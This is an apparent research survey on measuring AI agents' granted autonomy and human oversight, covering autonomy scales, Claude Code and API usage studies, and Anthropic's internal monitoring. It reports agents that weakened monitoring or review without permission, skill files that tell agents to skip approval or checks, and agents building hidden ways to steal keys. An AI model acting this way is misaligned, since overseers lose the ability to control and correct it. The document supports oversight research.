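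Inspecting an agent's code does not reveal all the relevant settings, because many agents also load "skills", packages of written instructions that people share and copy. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million skill files in English and estimate that about one in seventeen contains a line that loosens human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without asking the user. About 70% of these lines apply unconditionally. The estimate is rough, because the automatic detector behind it was right about 80% of the time. In a hand-labelled sample of candidate lines, 36% tightened oversight and 13% loosened it. Still, a skill can remove any checkpoint that exists only as an instruction elsewhere. Where software enforces the checkpoint, a skill can sometimes steer the agent around it, for instance by telling the agent to use an option that skips the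 usual checks.

### Separate scales for capability and permission

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil give each system one rating for capability and another for the autonomy it is allowed. The capability scale runs from C1, a model or tool that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. C3 is comparable to a junior operator and C4 to a senior one. The autonomy scale runs from A1 to A5. At A1, a person does the work and calls on the agent for single tasks. An A2 agent makes recommendations, but people carry out every action. An A3 agent acts under supervision. At A4, people set goals and limits in advance and don't approve individual steps. At A5, they set only policy.

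The capability rating limits the level a system can be given, so a C4 system can have at most A4. Reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the application.

Zheng and colleagues rate ExxonMobil's data-repair system as a whole at C4 because its specialised agents, each only C3, can together break a goal into steps and carry them out. A4 was technically feasible, but the company chose A3 because of the damage an unsupervised backfill job could do. At A3, a person monitors the results, approves consequential actions, and can intervene. The company accepted A3 rather than a lower level because people can check the output independently, each agent reasons in chains of only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. Zheng and colleagues think A2 would also work, with engineers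 carrying out the repairs that the system recommends.

A second system, which helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year, is rated C3 and operates at A2. Nobody can independently verify its answers in the same way, and a wrong choice of equipment size cannot be corrected once the equipment is down a well.

*ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, makes a similar distinction. It treats capability as a property of the system, while permission also depends on where the system works and who is around it. A robot that can run a warehouse by itself doesn't automatically get the same freedom in a care home. The scheme also requires more evidence for more autonomy, including more hours under supervision and fewer interventions.

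Two ratings roughly show the deployment overhang. The data-repair system is one level below its ceiling, and a company that rated all its agents could watch such gaps close. But A3 is a broad level. An A3 agent's actions can be approved by a person, be reversible, or have some other limit on the damage they cause. Of the two software firms compared earlier, the one that approves every command would have an A3 agent, and the one that lets its agent work overnight might also claim A3 if it kept good backups.

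Reversibility is also hard to judge. Zheng and colleagues call the repairs reversible but warn that a bad backfill job can silently lower data quality, and people can't reverse an error until they notice it. The ratings come from the company's own staff, who leave measuring how much such judgements vary to future work. The ceiling is better suited to approving systems than to tracking them. A tracker should record the risk a deployer takes by giving A4 authority to a C2 system, but this scheme doesn't permit that combination.

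### The data-repair system under all four methods

Zheng and colleagues rated the data-repair system only on their own scales. The other entries in this table are inferences from their description of the system, and an assessor with access to it might change some of them.

| Method | What the assessor records | Likely result | If a stronger model replaces the current one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by Stix and colleagues | Drilling data that other systems use; access to logs and backfill jobs; approval for consequential repairs | A list of restrictions, with no overall level | Reviewers repeat the assessment |
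| Levels of Feng and colleagues | A person approves consequential repairs and otherwise leaves the system to work | Level 4 of 5 | Any certificate may lapse until the developer renews it |
| Code inspection by Cihon and colleagues | Set tools, a cap on repeated loops, some human input, audit logs | Mostly middle scores; environment unclear | The scores stay the same |
| Scales of Zheng and colleagues | The system can pursue a goal in several steps, but may act only under supervision | C4 for capability, A3 for permission | Capability may rise; permission stays at A3 unless the company changes it |

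The same arrangement is a 4 on one five-point scale and a 3 on another. This difference matters because the scales don't move together. If ExxonMobil limited the system to recommending repairs, the system's allowed autonomy would fall by one level, from A3 to A2. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, it would probably fall by two or three, since engineers would be doing much of the work. The code inspection score for human involvement could even go up, because a system that only writes recommendations may have no reason to consult anyone while it runs.

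The methods also differ on how much the setting matters. The review by Stix and colleagues depends heavily on whether the context is high-stakes. They note that the European Union's cybersecurity rules include energy among the highly critical sectors, but a reviewer could reasonably decide that a data platform, unlike a drilling rig, is not a high-stakes context. Code inspection ignores the setting, so a tool that starts backfill jobs would get the same score whether it acts on a test database or on live drilling data.

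When only the model changes, the scores should stay the same if the aim is to track how much authority people hand over, but somebody needs to reassess the agent if the aim is to judge risk. A regulator couldn't simply pool ratings from companies that used different methods.

### Settings and practice

All four methods rely heavily on settings, which show what a deployer permits rather than what happens. *Auditable Agents* (2026) makes this point about scans of code before deployment. A scan might find that an agent can query customer records without an approval step, but that doesn't prove that anything will go wrong. Likewise, a scan that finds an approval step doesn't guarantee that the step works when the agent is running.

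An assessor who reads only an agent's instructions can miss access it has been given through other settings. In Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests, a reviewer would have had to check the network configuration to find the open connection.

Even an accurate record can go out of date quickly, for example when an administrator adds a tool or an employee installs a skill that someone else wrote. Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skill files into families and found that 2.4% of the families with loosening lines accounted for half of all copies of such skills. People who copied these skills rarely changed the wording on oversight, so one author's shortcut can end up in many organisations that never considered it. The two open-source scanners they tested caught at most 46% of the loosening lines. A company could rerun a code inspection at little cost every time a configuration or skill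 file changed, but it could hardly convene a review meeting or apply for a new certificate that often.

But even an up-to-date record would leave out how people use the authority they have kept and how often the agent runs. ExxonMobil's system is at A3 whether the engineer studies each backfill job or approves forty in a row without reading them, and whether it runs one job a month or a hundred a day. To tell these cases apart, someone has to look at what the agent and the engineer did.

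## Measuring granted autonomy from usage records

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses records from two sources to examine what agents and their users did. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026, so its figures are now about ten months old or more. They describe models with much shorter time horizons than today's.

One source of usage records is Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, which lets the company follow a whole session and see when the user approved an action, interrupted, or let the agent continue. But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software, which they can test before releasing. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so people there may supervise agents differently.

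The other source is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The sample covers thousands of customers, although nearly half the calls are for software engineering. Anthropic cannot reliably link these calls into sessions, so it has to judge each one in isolation. It can see that an agent sent an email and what instructions the agent had at that point, but not the full sequence of steps or whether an employee checked the work afterwards.

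### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic measured working time in Claude Code by timing each turn, from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people came back from the holidays with more tightly defined work.

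The 45-minute figure therefore does not measure ordinary use. It is still relevant to risk, because a million turns would include about a thousand of that length.

Working time is a rough measure of granted autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. If a new model is twice as fast, the same unsupervised job takes half as long, and autonomy appears to fall although the user has changed nothing. Turns also get shorter when an agent splits its work among several helpers that run at once, and longer when people attempt more ambitious tasks. Even if every existing user delegates more each month, the median can stay flat if enough cautious beginners join. Anthropic sees only the net result of these changes, so a steady median doesn't show that individual users' habits stayed the same.

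Two later sets of records give roughly similar figures for Claude Code. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses data from customers of Jellyfish, a company that analyses software teams' work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions with various coding agents, collected from developers who had agreed to publish their logs.

| Source | Period | Median | 99.9th percentile |
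|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | February to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the users and methods differ. Jellyfish's figures also include idle time, so they can overstate how much autonomy an agent had. In a small sample of the longest runs, its researchers found one agent that had spent more than three hours waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that was checking something every ten minutes and producing no output.

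### Approvals and interruptions

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that some people may just be changing a default that didn't suit them. There may also be a selection effect. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

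Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This makes sense because a user who approves every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt the agent. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring their agents.

Most interruptions seem to have little to do with safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have done that. The rising rate of interruptions may partly reflect harder tasks, which need more human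 input.

Interruptions are also only a small part of supervision. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they objected to what the agent had done, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. They objected about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code. Many people evidently let the agent finish and then check the result. Checking afterward works for unreleased code, but not for actions that people can't undo.

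The two studies differ on how often Claude Code stops to ask a question. Anthropic found that it asked more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Different users or changes to the product might explain the difference. Anthropic counts these questions as an important kind of oversight, and there may be much less of it than the February figures suggest.

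Approvals are weak evidence of supervision. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, but some approvals are careless. One participant in an interview study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. Turning on auto-approve may therefore remove less supervision than it appears to.

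The August announcement also makes the auto-approve figures out of date. Anthropic made auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most permission prompts, the default on several of its subscription plans. In February, a session without manual approvals usually meant that the user had chosen to work that way, but now it may only mean that the user kept the default settings. If Anthropic repeated the study, it would probably find many more such sessions and would have to separate the effect of users' growing trust from the effect of the new default.

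### Tool calls from other companies' agents

For the API sample, Anthropic had Claude read each tool call in context and judge its risk and the level of human involvement. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

People were less involved in complex work. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who delegate more.

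These figures probably overstate human involvement. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain a message from a person who isn't steering the agent, such as a message the agent has been asked to moderate. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds. But a customer's employees may also review an agent's work later, in a system Anthropic can't see, and the estimates leave this out. The sizes of both errors are unknown, so the true figure could be far from 73%.

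The irreversible share, about 8,000 calls in the sample, is a share of actions, not of agents or jobs. If an agent makes 200 tool calls to process each customer refund and only the last one sends the money, 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, even though every job ends with an irreversible action. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly.

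Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot programme in which Stanford researchers studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. In over half of them, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This is much less reassuring than the 0.8%, but the two findings are compatible. Someone who asks Claude about a legal problem may act on the advice with serious results, although Claude itself has done nothing irreversible. The apparent risk therefore depends heavily on whether researchers count the agent's actions or the purpose they serve.

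The measurement also depends on how researchers word the question. Claude answers it for each conversation, and the researchers see only totals and summaries, because reading the conversations would invade users' privacy. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even when there is little evidence for it. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question from a team at Oxford because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had made the results misleading. The February study reduced this problem by letting Claude answer "not inferable". Anthropic also validated the results against internal data where it could, but outsiders can't check the individual judgements.

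Anthropic also had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Few groups scored high on both. The highest-risk group it lists, agents building hidden ways to steal the keys that give access to software services, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes many such cases are security tests. Other groups had high autonomy and low risk. Agents that trade cryptocurrency, for example, averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. A group's average can also hide one dangerous action among many routine ones.

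To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out any group with too few calls or customers. This is a serious gap for anyone tracking loss of control, which could involve just a few systems in very consequential roles. If a single electricity company let Claude operate part of its grid, those calls could count towards the overall percentages, but nobody could tell from the groups that this use existed.

### Who makes the decisions

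A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), avoids some of the problems with working time. Researchers had a model list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each one to Claude or the user. Planning decisions concern what to do and what counts as finished. Execution decisions include which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

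Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. It took about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. A typical prompt from a novice in the subject led to about five actions, compared with twelve for an expert.

These measures are closer to granted autonomy than working time is, because a faster model doesn't change them. But they don't show how much each decision matters. Naming a file and deleting a database are both execution decisions, so a user who made 20% of such decisions might have made all the important ones or none of them. A decision by Claude also doesn't prove that the user meant to delegate it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%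 of the sessions examined from the collection by Baumann and colleagues.

The biggest omission is non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs as part of an automated process. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity and that measuring it is a priority. Nobody is there to make decisions during such runs, so including them would probably raise the average share of decisions made by Claude.

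### Working time and time horizon

The February study compares its figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, had a time horizon of nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, or about a seventh of that. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, so the ratio does not show that people were letting the model do only a seventh of what it could.

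METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the task, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude ran. If Claude works seven times as fast as a skilled person, it finishes a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, and the gap disappears. If Claude spent half of its 42 minutes waiting for tests to run, it worked for only 21 minutes, and the gap is wider than it looks. Nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing Claude's speed on the tasks people gave it.

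The success rates differ as well. A model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, and few people would leave it unsupervised on important work at that failure rate. With b set to 1 for illustration, the time horizon formula implies that a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds 95% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. At seven times human speed, the model would finish those tasks in a little over two minutes. A user who wanted 95% reliability would therefore have short turns even if they gave the model every task it could do that reliably.

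In ordinary use, unlike in METR's tests, Claude stops to ask questions and people interrupt it, and either one ends the turn. A six-hour project with a question every half hour would therefore appear in Anthropic's data as a dozen or so short turns.

A fairer comparison would use how long delegated tasks would take a person. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimated this for Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, using a small random sample of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. A model read the requests and estimated how long each would take an experienced person. The share of active users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

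This is good evidence that people were delegating larger tasks, but the May figures are now more than six months old. They also count requests whether or not Codex succeeded, and a user who made one eight-hour request and a hundred tiny ones in a month counts towards the 25.6%. The estimates of task length are rough too. METR tested a similar method on 34 of its staff's sessions, and the model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human ones (*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents*, 2026), so some of the eight-hour requests may really be three-hour ones.

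The twelvefold rise also can't be compared with the doubling time of time horizons. If many users' largest requests were just under eight hours, a modest increase in size would push them all above eight hours.

### The evidence for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its data that there was a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. Its main evidence is that the longest turns lengthened steadily across several model releases. If working time depended only on capability, it should have jumped with each better model. Anthropic infers that the rise had other causes, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to Claude Code. If people could get longer turns from the models they already had, those models had been capable of more autonomy than they were exercising.

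This is reasonable, but a smooth curve is weak evidence. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and people may take weeks to find out what a new model can do. Improvements to the product also make the agent more capable, even if the underlying model is the same. The pattern also didn't hold up well in later data from Jellyfish Research, where a new model seems to have mattered, at least for a while. The longest turns with Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, they spiked above 150 minutes before settling near 90.

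Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff gave the agent more freedom and got better results, but this would also happen if the models had improved and users had reasonably intervened less in response. Autonomy and ability rose together over this period, whereas an overhang requires autonomy to lag behind ability.

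Comparisons that hold the model fixed are more convincing. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates how much Claude decides for itself from 1 to 5. The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, its agent for general office work. About two thirds of this difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. The difference in average ratings was still 0.26 points when both groups used Sonnet, Claude's mid-range model. So the same model has more freedom in one product than in another, although people who choose Claude Code may already be more comfortable delegating.

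Even this doesn't prove that users were too cautious. A model can handle more autonomy only if its mistakes are tolerable, and that depends on the setting as well as the model. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 66% of answers about granting agents more autonomy mentioned reliability, and 59% included a request for limits on what the agent could do, ways to see what it was doing, or ways to undo it. Some of the overhang therefore reflects missing safeguards, and a deployer without backups has good reason to restrict even a very reliable agent.

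OpenAI's records suggest how much more people could delegate to existing models. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week of June 2026, about 67% of Codex users at other organisations never ran more than one agent at a time, compared with about 11% at OpenAI, where nearly 29% ran five or more at once. They argue that people would use a model in similar ways wherever they had access to it if adoption depended only on what the model can do. OpenAI's users have no usage limits, get training, and share tips with colleagues, and much of their work suits the tool. Other companies can't copy all of that, but they could copy some of it fairly quickly, without waiting for a better model.

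## Measuring delegation inside AI companies

OpenAI's staff run far more agents at once than its customers do, and part of the work they delegate is building the company's next model. A developer's use of its own models inside the company is called internal deployment. People who worry about loss of control watch it more closely than any other kind of delegation.

One reason to measure delegation inside AI companies is that the work produces AI models. An agent's mistake in a customer's billing system mostly harms that customer, but a mistake in the code that trains a model can end up in the model and reach everyone who uses it. A better model may also be a better researcher and help build a still better model, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that the full version, in which AI systems build their own successors, might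 increase the risk of people losing control. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight."

Internal deployment is also hard to see from outside. A developer can use a model for research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and records of customer use won't show that work. There is no separate deployer to set limits, so the company that wants the research done quickly also decides what the agents may do without approval.

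Capability tests don't measure how much AI companies delegate to their agents. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. For example, it reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But this figure is weak evidence about delegation, because an engineer could reach it either by planning every change or by letting Claude decide everything.

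### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies automate their research and how this affects oversight. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing an agent's code for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs, oversight achieved is how much it gets, and the oversight gap is the difference between the two. Oversight capacity is how much oversight a company could achieve with its expertise, staff and tools.

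Suppose a team's agents produce 100 code changes a week that need a person's review. The team has time to review 80, but with a deadline coming it reviews only 50. The gap is 50 unreviewed changes, and the team has the capacity to review 30 more. Then the agents speed up and produce 300 changes a week, while a new checking tool lets the team review 160. If the team reviews all 160, it is reviewing more than three times as many changes as before, but the gap has still grown to 140.

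In practice, oversight demand can't be measured in such simple units. Companies and regulators may disagree about how much research speed to give up for more safety, so Chan and colleagues track changes in demand rather than its absolute level. Without that level, nobody can calculate the gap by subtraction. At best, a company could tell whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

Automation could strengthen or weaken oversight inside AI companies. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Agents can also take over routine work and leave researchers more time for review, though a company may prefer to use that time to make models more capable. But agents also produce more work to check, and their results may be harder to understand. Researchers who stop writing code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to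 spot errors. A company might also employ fewer researchers, which would leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a small group with few checks on it.

The table sorts the 14 metrics by the part of the gap they inform. Several appear more than once.

| Part of the gap | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Oversight demand | Comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on research tasks; tests for misaligned behaviour; AI use in high-stakes decisions; defects in AI's work by level of review; incidents of AI subverting research; lists of what AI may do |
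| Oversight capacity | Trials of whether monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research; staff views on AI's usefulness; number and performance of researchers |
| Oversight achieved | AI use in high-stakes decisions; researchers' time; defects in AI's work by level of review; number of researchers |
| None directly (these track automation or the pace of progress) | AI's scores on research tasks; gains in computing efficiency; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending |

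Only the metrics on high-stakes decisions and on defects cover both the demand for oversight and the oversight achieved. The last row contains some of the easiest figures to collect, because companies already track their spending and computing power closely. A company that published only those figures would show that automation was increasing, but not whether oversight was keeping up. None of the 14 metrics directly tests whether researchers still understand the work, which would require some kind of comprehension audit.

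### High-stakes decisions

Chan and colleagues suggest measuring AI's part in high-stakes decisions with a short survey each time a company makes one, for example about launching a training run, dividing computing power among teams, or deploying a model. The people involved would tick what AI had done: proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that they adopted more or less unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI had been and describe how they had overseen it. A company could add the questions to its existing sign-off forms.

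This measure comes closer to capturing loss of control than most measures of delegation because it singles out important decisions, which Anthropic's count of decisions in coding sessions did not. But a high rate of adopted recommendations is as hard to interpret as a high rate of approved permission prompts. The answers are also subjective, and researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

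METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and earlier research showing that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Asking staff about one named decision on the day it happens would avoid some of these problems, because they wouldn't have to estimate a general effect, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to understate.

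### Researchers' time

Another proposal is software that records how researchers divide their day, perhaps with an AI system classifying what is on their screens. It would separate ordinary research, such as writing code and designing experiments, from directing AI and reviewing its output. According to Chan and colleagues, a large shift of time from ordinary research to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation. The hours spent on review would also show how much oversight people perform. The software couldn't record how hard anyone was concentrating, and employees may object to it.

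The number of hours spent on review is more informative than the share of working time it takes up. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of writing code and 20 of reviewing it. If agents make the writing ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, and review rises from 20% of the time to 71%, even though people review the code no more carefully than before. Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the constraint on output there.

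Anthropic has published some data of this kind from an October study of its own workforce, which Fortin (2026) summarises in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, a software vendor's blog post. By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour those employees worked, and engineers were saving five times as many code changes as six months earlier. Even non-technical staff would have needed more than half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If engineers had doubled their review time while the number of changes rose fivefold, each change would have received 40% of the review time it used to get.

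The 80% in the title of the post is the share of an interactive session that Claude spent idle, waiting for a person to answer. This is partly good for oversight, because the agent didn't go ahead without an answer. But it also means that checkpoints slow the work down a lot. A company could remove most of the waiting by turning on auto-approve, and a manager who tracked only idle time would see this as an improvement.

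### Defects by level of review

A company would check whether review works by randomly sampling what AI produces, such as code changes, analyses of experiments, and logs of how it monitored a training run. For each item, the company would record whether and how closely a person reviewed it, whether AI helped with the review, and any defects, including how serious they were and when they were found. Chan and colleagues describe this as the metric that directly tracks the oversight gap. If defects become more common, the gap has probably widened, and if the level of review has stayed the same, AI's work probably needs more oversight than before.

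The measured effect of review depends heavily on whether a company counts defects found before a change goes live. Suppose people review 500 of 1,000 code changes, and 50 changes in each half are defective. Reviewers find 40 of the 50 in their half, and 15 of the 50 in the other half are discovered when something breaks. The recorded defect rate is then at least 8% for reviewed changes and 3% for unreviewed ones, so review appears to make the code worse. If the company counts only defects discovered after a change goes live, and the 10 that reviewers missed are discovered at the same rate as those in the unreviewed half, the rates are 0.6% and 3%, which shows the benefit of review.

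Even then, a company would probably send its riskiest changes to reviewers, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Some defects also go unnoticed for a long time, especially in scientific work, where reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect. Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take more effort than any of their other measures of oversight inside companies, although it comes closest to measuring what they care about.

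### Lists of what AI may do

The last of these four proposals is a permission list of the actions AI may take and the human approval each one needs. Entries could include changing live code, starting a training run, deploying a model, and accessing sensitive data. For each, the company would give the default rule and any notable exceptions.

A permission list is relatively easy to make, since a company that uses agents must already have decided what to permit. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics show automation only after it has happened. Unlike most of the other metrics, a permission list can change on the day a company grants new authority, before any agent has used it.

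Like any record of settings, the list may differ from what people do in practice. An entry such as "may change live code" could cover a spelling correction or a new training method, but a list detailed enough to separate them might not match any other company's. The list also doesn't account for reliability. An agent that almost never fails might need less oversight when starting a training run than a tired engineer would.

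The metrics are more informative together. If the permission list grew longer while defects that reached live systems became rarer, the company might be trusting better agents. Chan and colleagues say it could be a serious concern if AI's part in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects both rose.

### A task list and a scale

A company needs a list of its research tasks before it can report how much of its research it has delegated. The usual source for such lists is O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 US jobs. The first task in its entry for computer scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

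*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a more detailed list. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. One category covers operations and splits into watching training runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping released models available to users. Epoch AI split a task further whenever its parts could plausibly be automated at very different times, then rated each task from 0 to 5.

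| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | None |
| 1, marginal | Handy now and then, for instance to look something up, but the work stays the same |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves some parts; a person does most of the driving and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
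| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The step from 3 to 4 matters most for delegation, because the person goes from directing the work to supervising it. But a task rated 4 is nearly a 5 if the person approves the result without reading it. The scale also doesn't measure stakes, so launching a very large training run and writing a memo about it could get the same rating.

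Epoch AI presents the ratings as subjective and the list as a first attempt. Epoch AI doesn't know which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up dramatically. Some tasks might never matter. For example, AI systems may not need to write memos to each other. Future systems might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list of human tasks would then miss the important work.

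### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026, Anthropic applied this scale to itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic says it wants to give the public and governments a better view of AI development while they consider whether to slow it down.

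A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes Anthropic's method. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged the tasks in a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how Anthropic's staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

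By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

This is a very large change for six months, and it concerns what people at Anthropic delegate in practice, not a test score. At level 4, a person still supervises and approves, so the 26% does not mean that a quarter of Anthropic's research runs without people. The scale also moves in whole steps, so if Claude was already doing nearly all of a task in February under close direction, a modest loosening of that direction would lift the task from level 3 to level 4. More than 64% of the work was at level 3 in August, so the share that Claude leads could jump again without a dramatic change in how people work.

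The February figure may be less certain than the August one. The task list comes from July's records, and if Anthropic used it for both months, the list would miss work that people did in February but had dropped by July. Any such percentage also depends on how finely a company divides its work and how it weights each part. Splitting one automated task into three would raise the share without anyone delegating more work.

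Claude judges its own contribution, so the 26% is too high if it regularly overrates itself, though the rise since February would be less affected as long as the bias stayed the same. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's measurements, says an outside check would need a shared method and either a third party or another company's model to test the judge. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company, although in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

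Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate most of its research and still depend on people for one task, such as choosing what to study. Progress might then speed up only a little. When AI took over that last task, progress could accelerate sharply while the measured share of automation barely moved. A figure of 26% therefore doesn't mean that a company is about a quarter of the way to recursive self-improvement. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports Anthropic's concern that AI will come to lead by making more of the consequential decisions, including which direction research should take. A survey of high-stakes decisions could show this shift, which can't be seen in a share of all work.

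### What Anthropic's monitoring catches

Anthropic's oversight figures help show how much of the supervision people do themselves. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform alone, and Park reports that monitoring covered 100% of agents' actions. One system checks actions before they run and blocks or changes dangerous ones. According to IT之家, it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions agents made that month. A second system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

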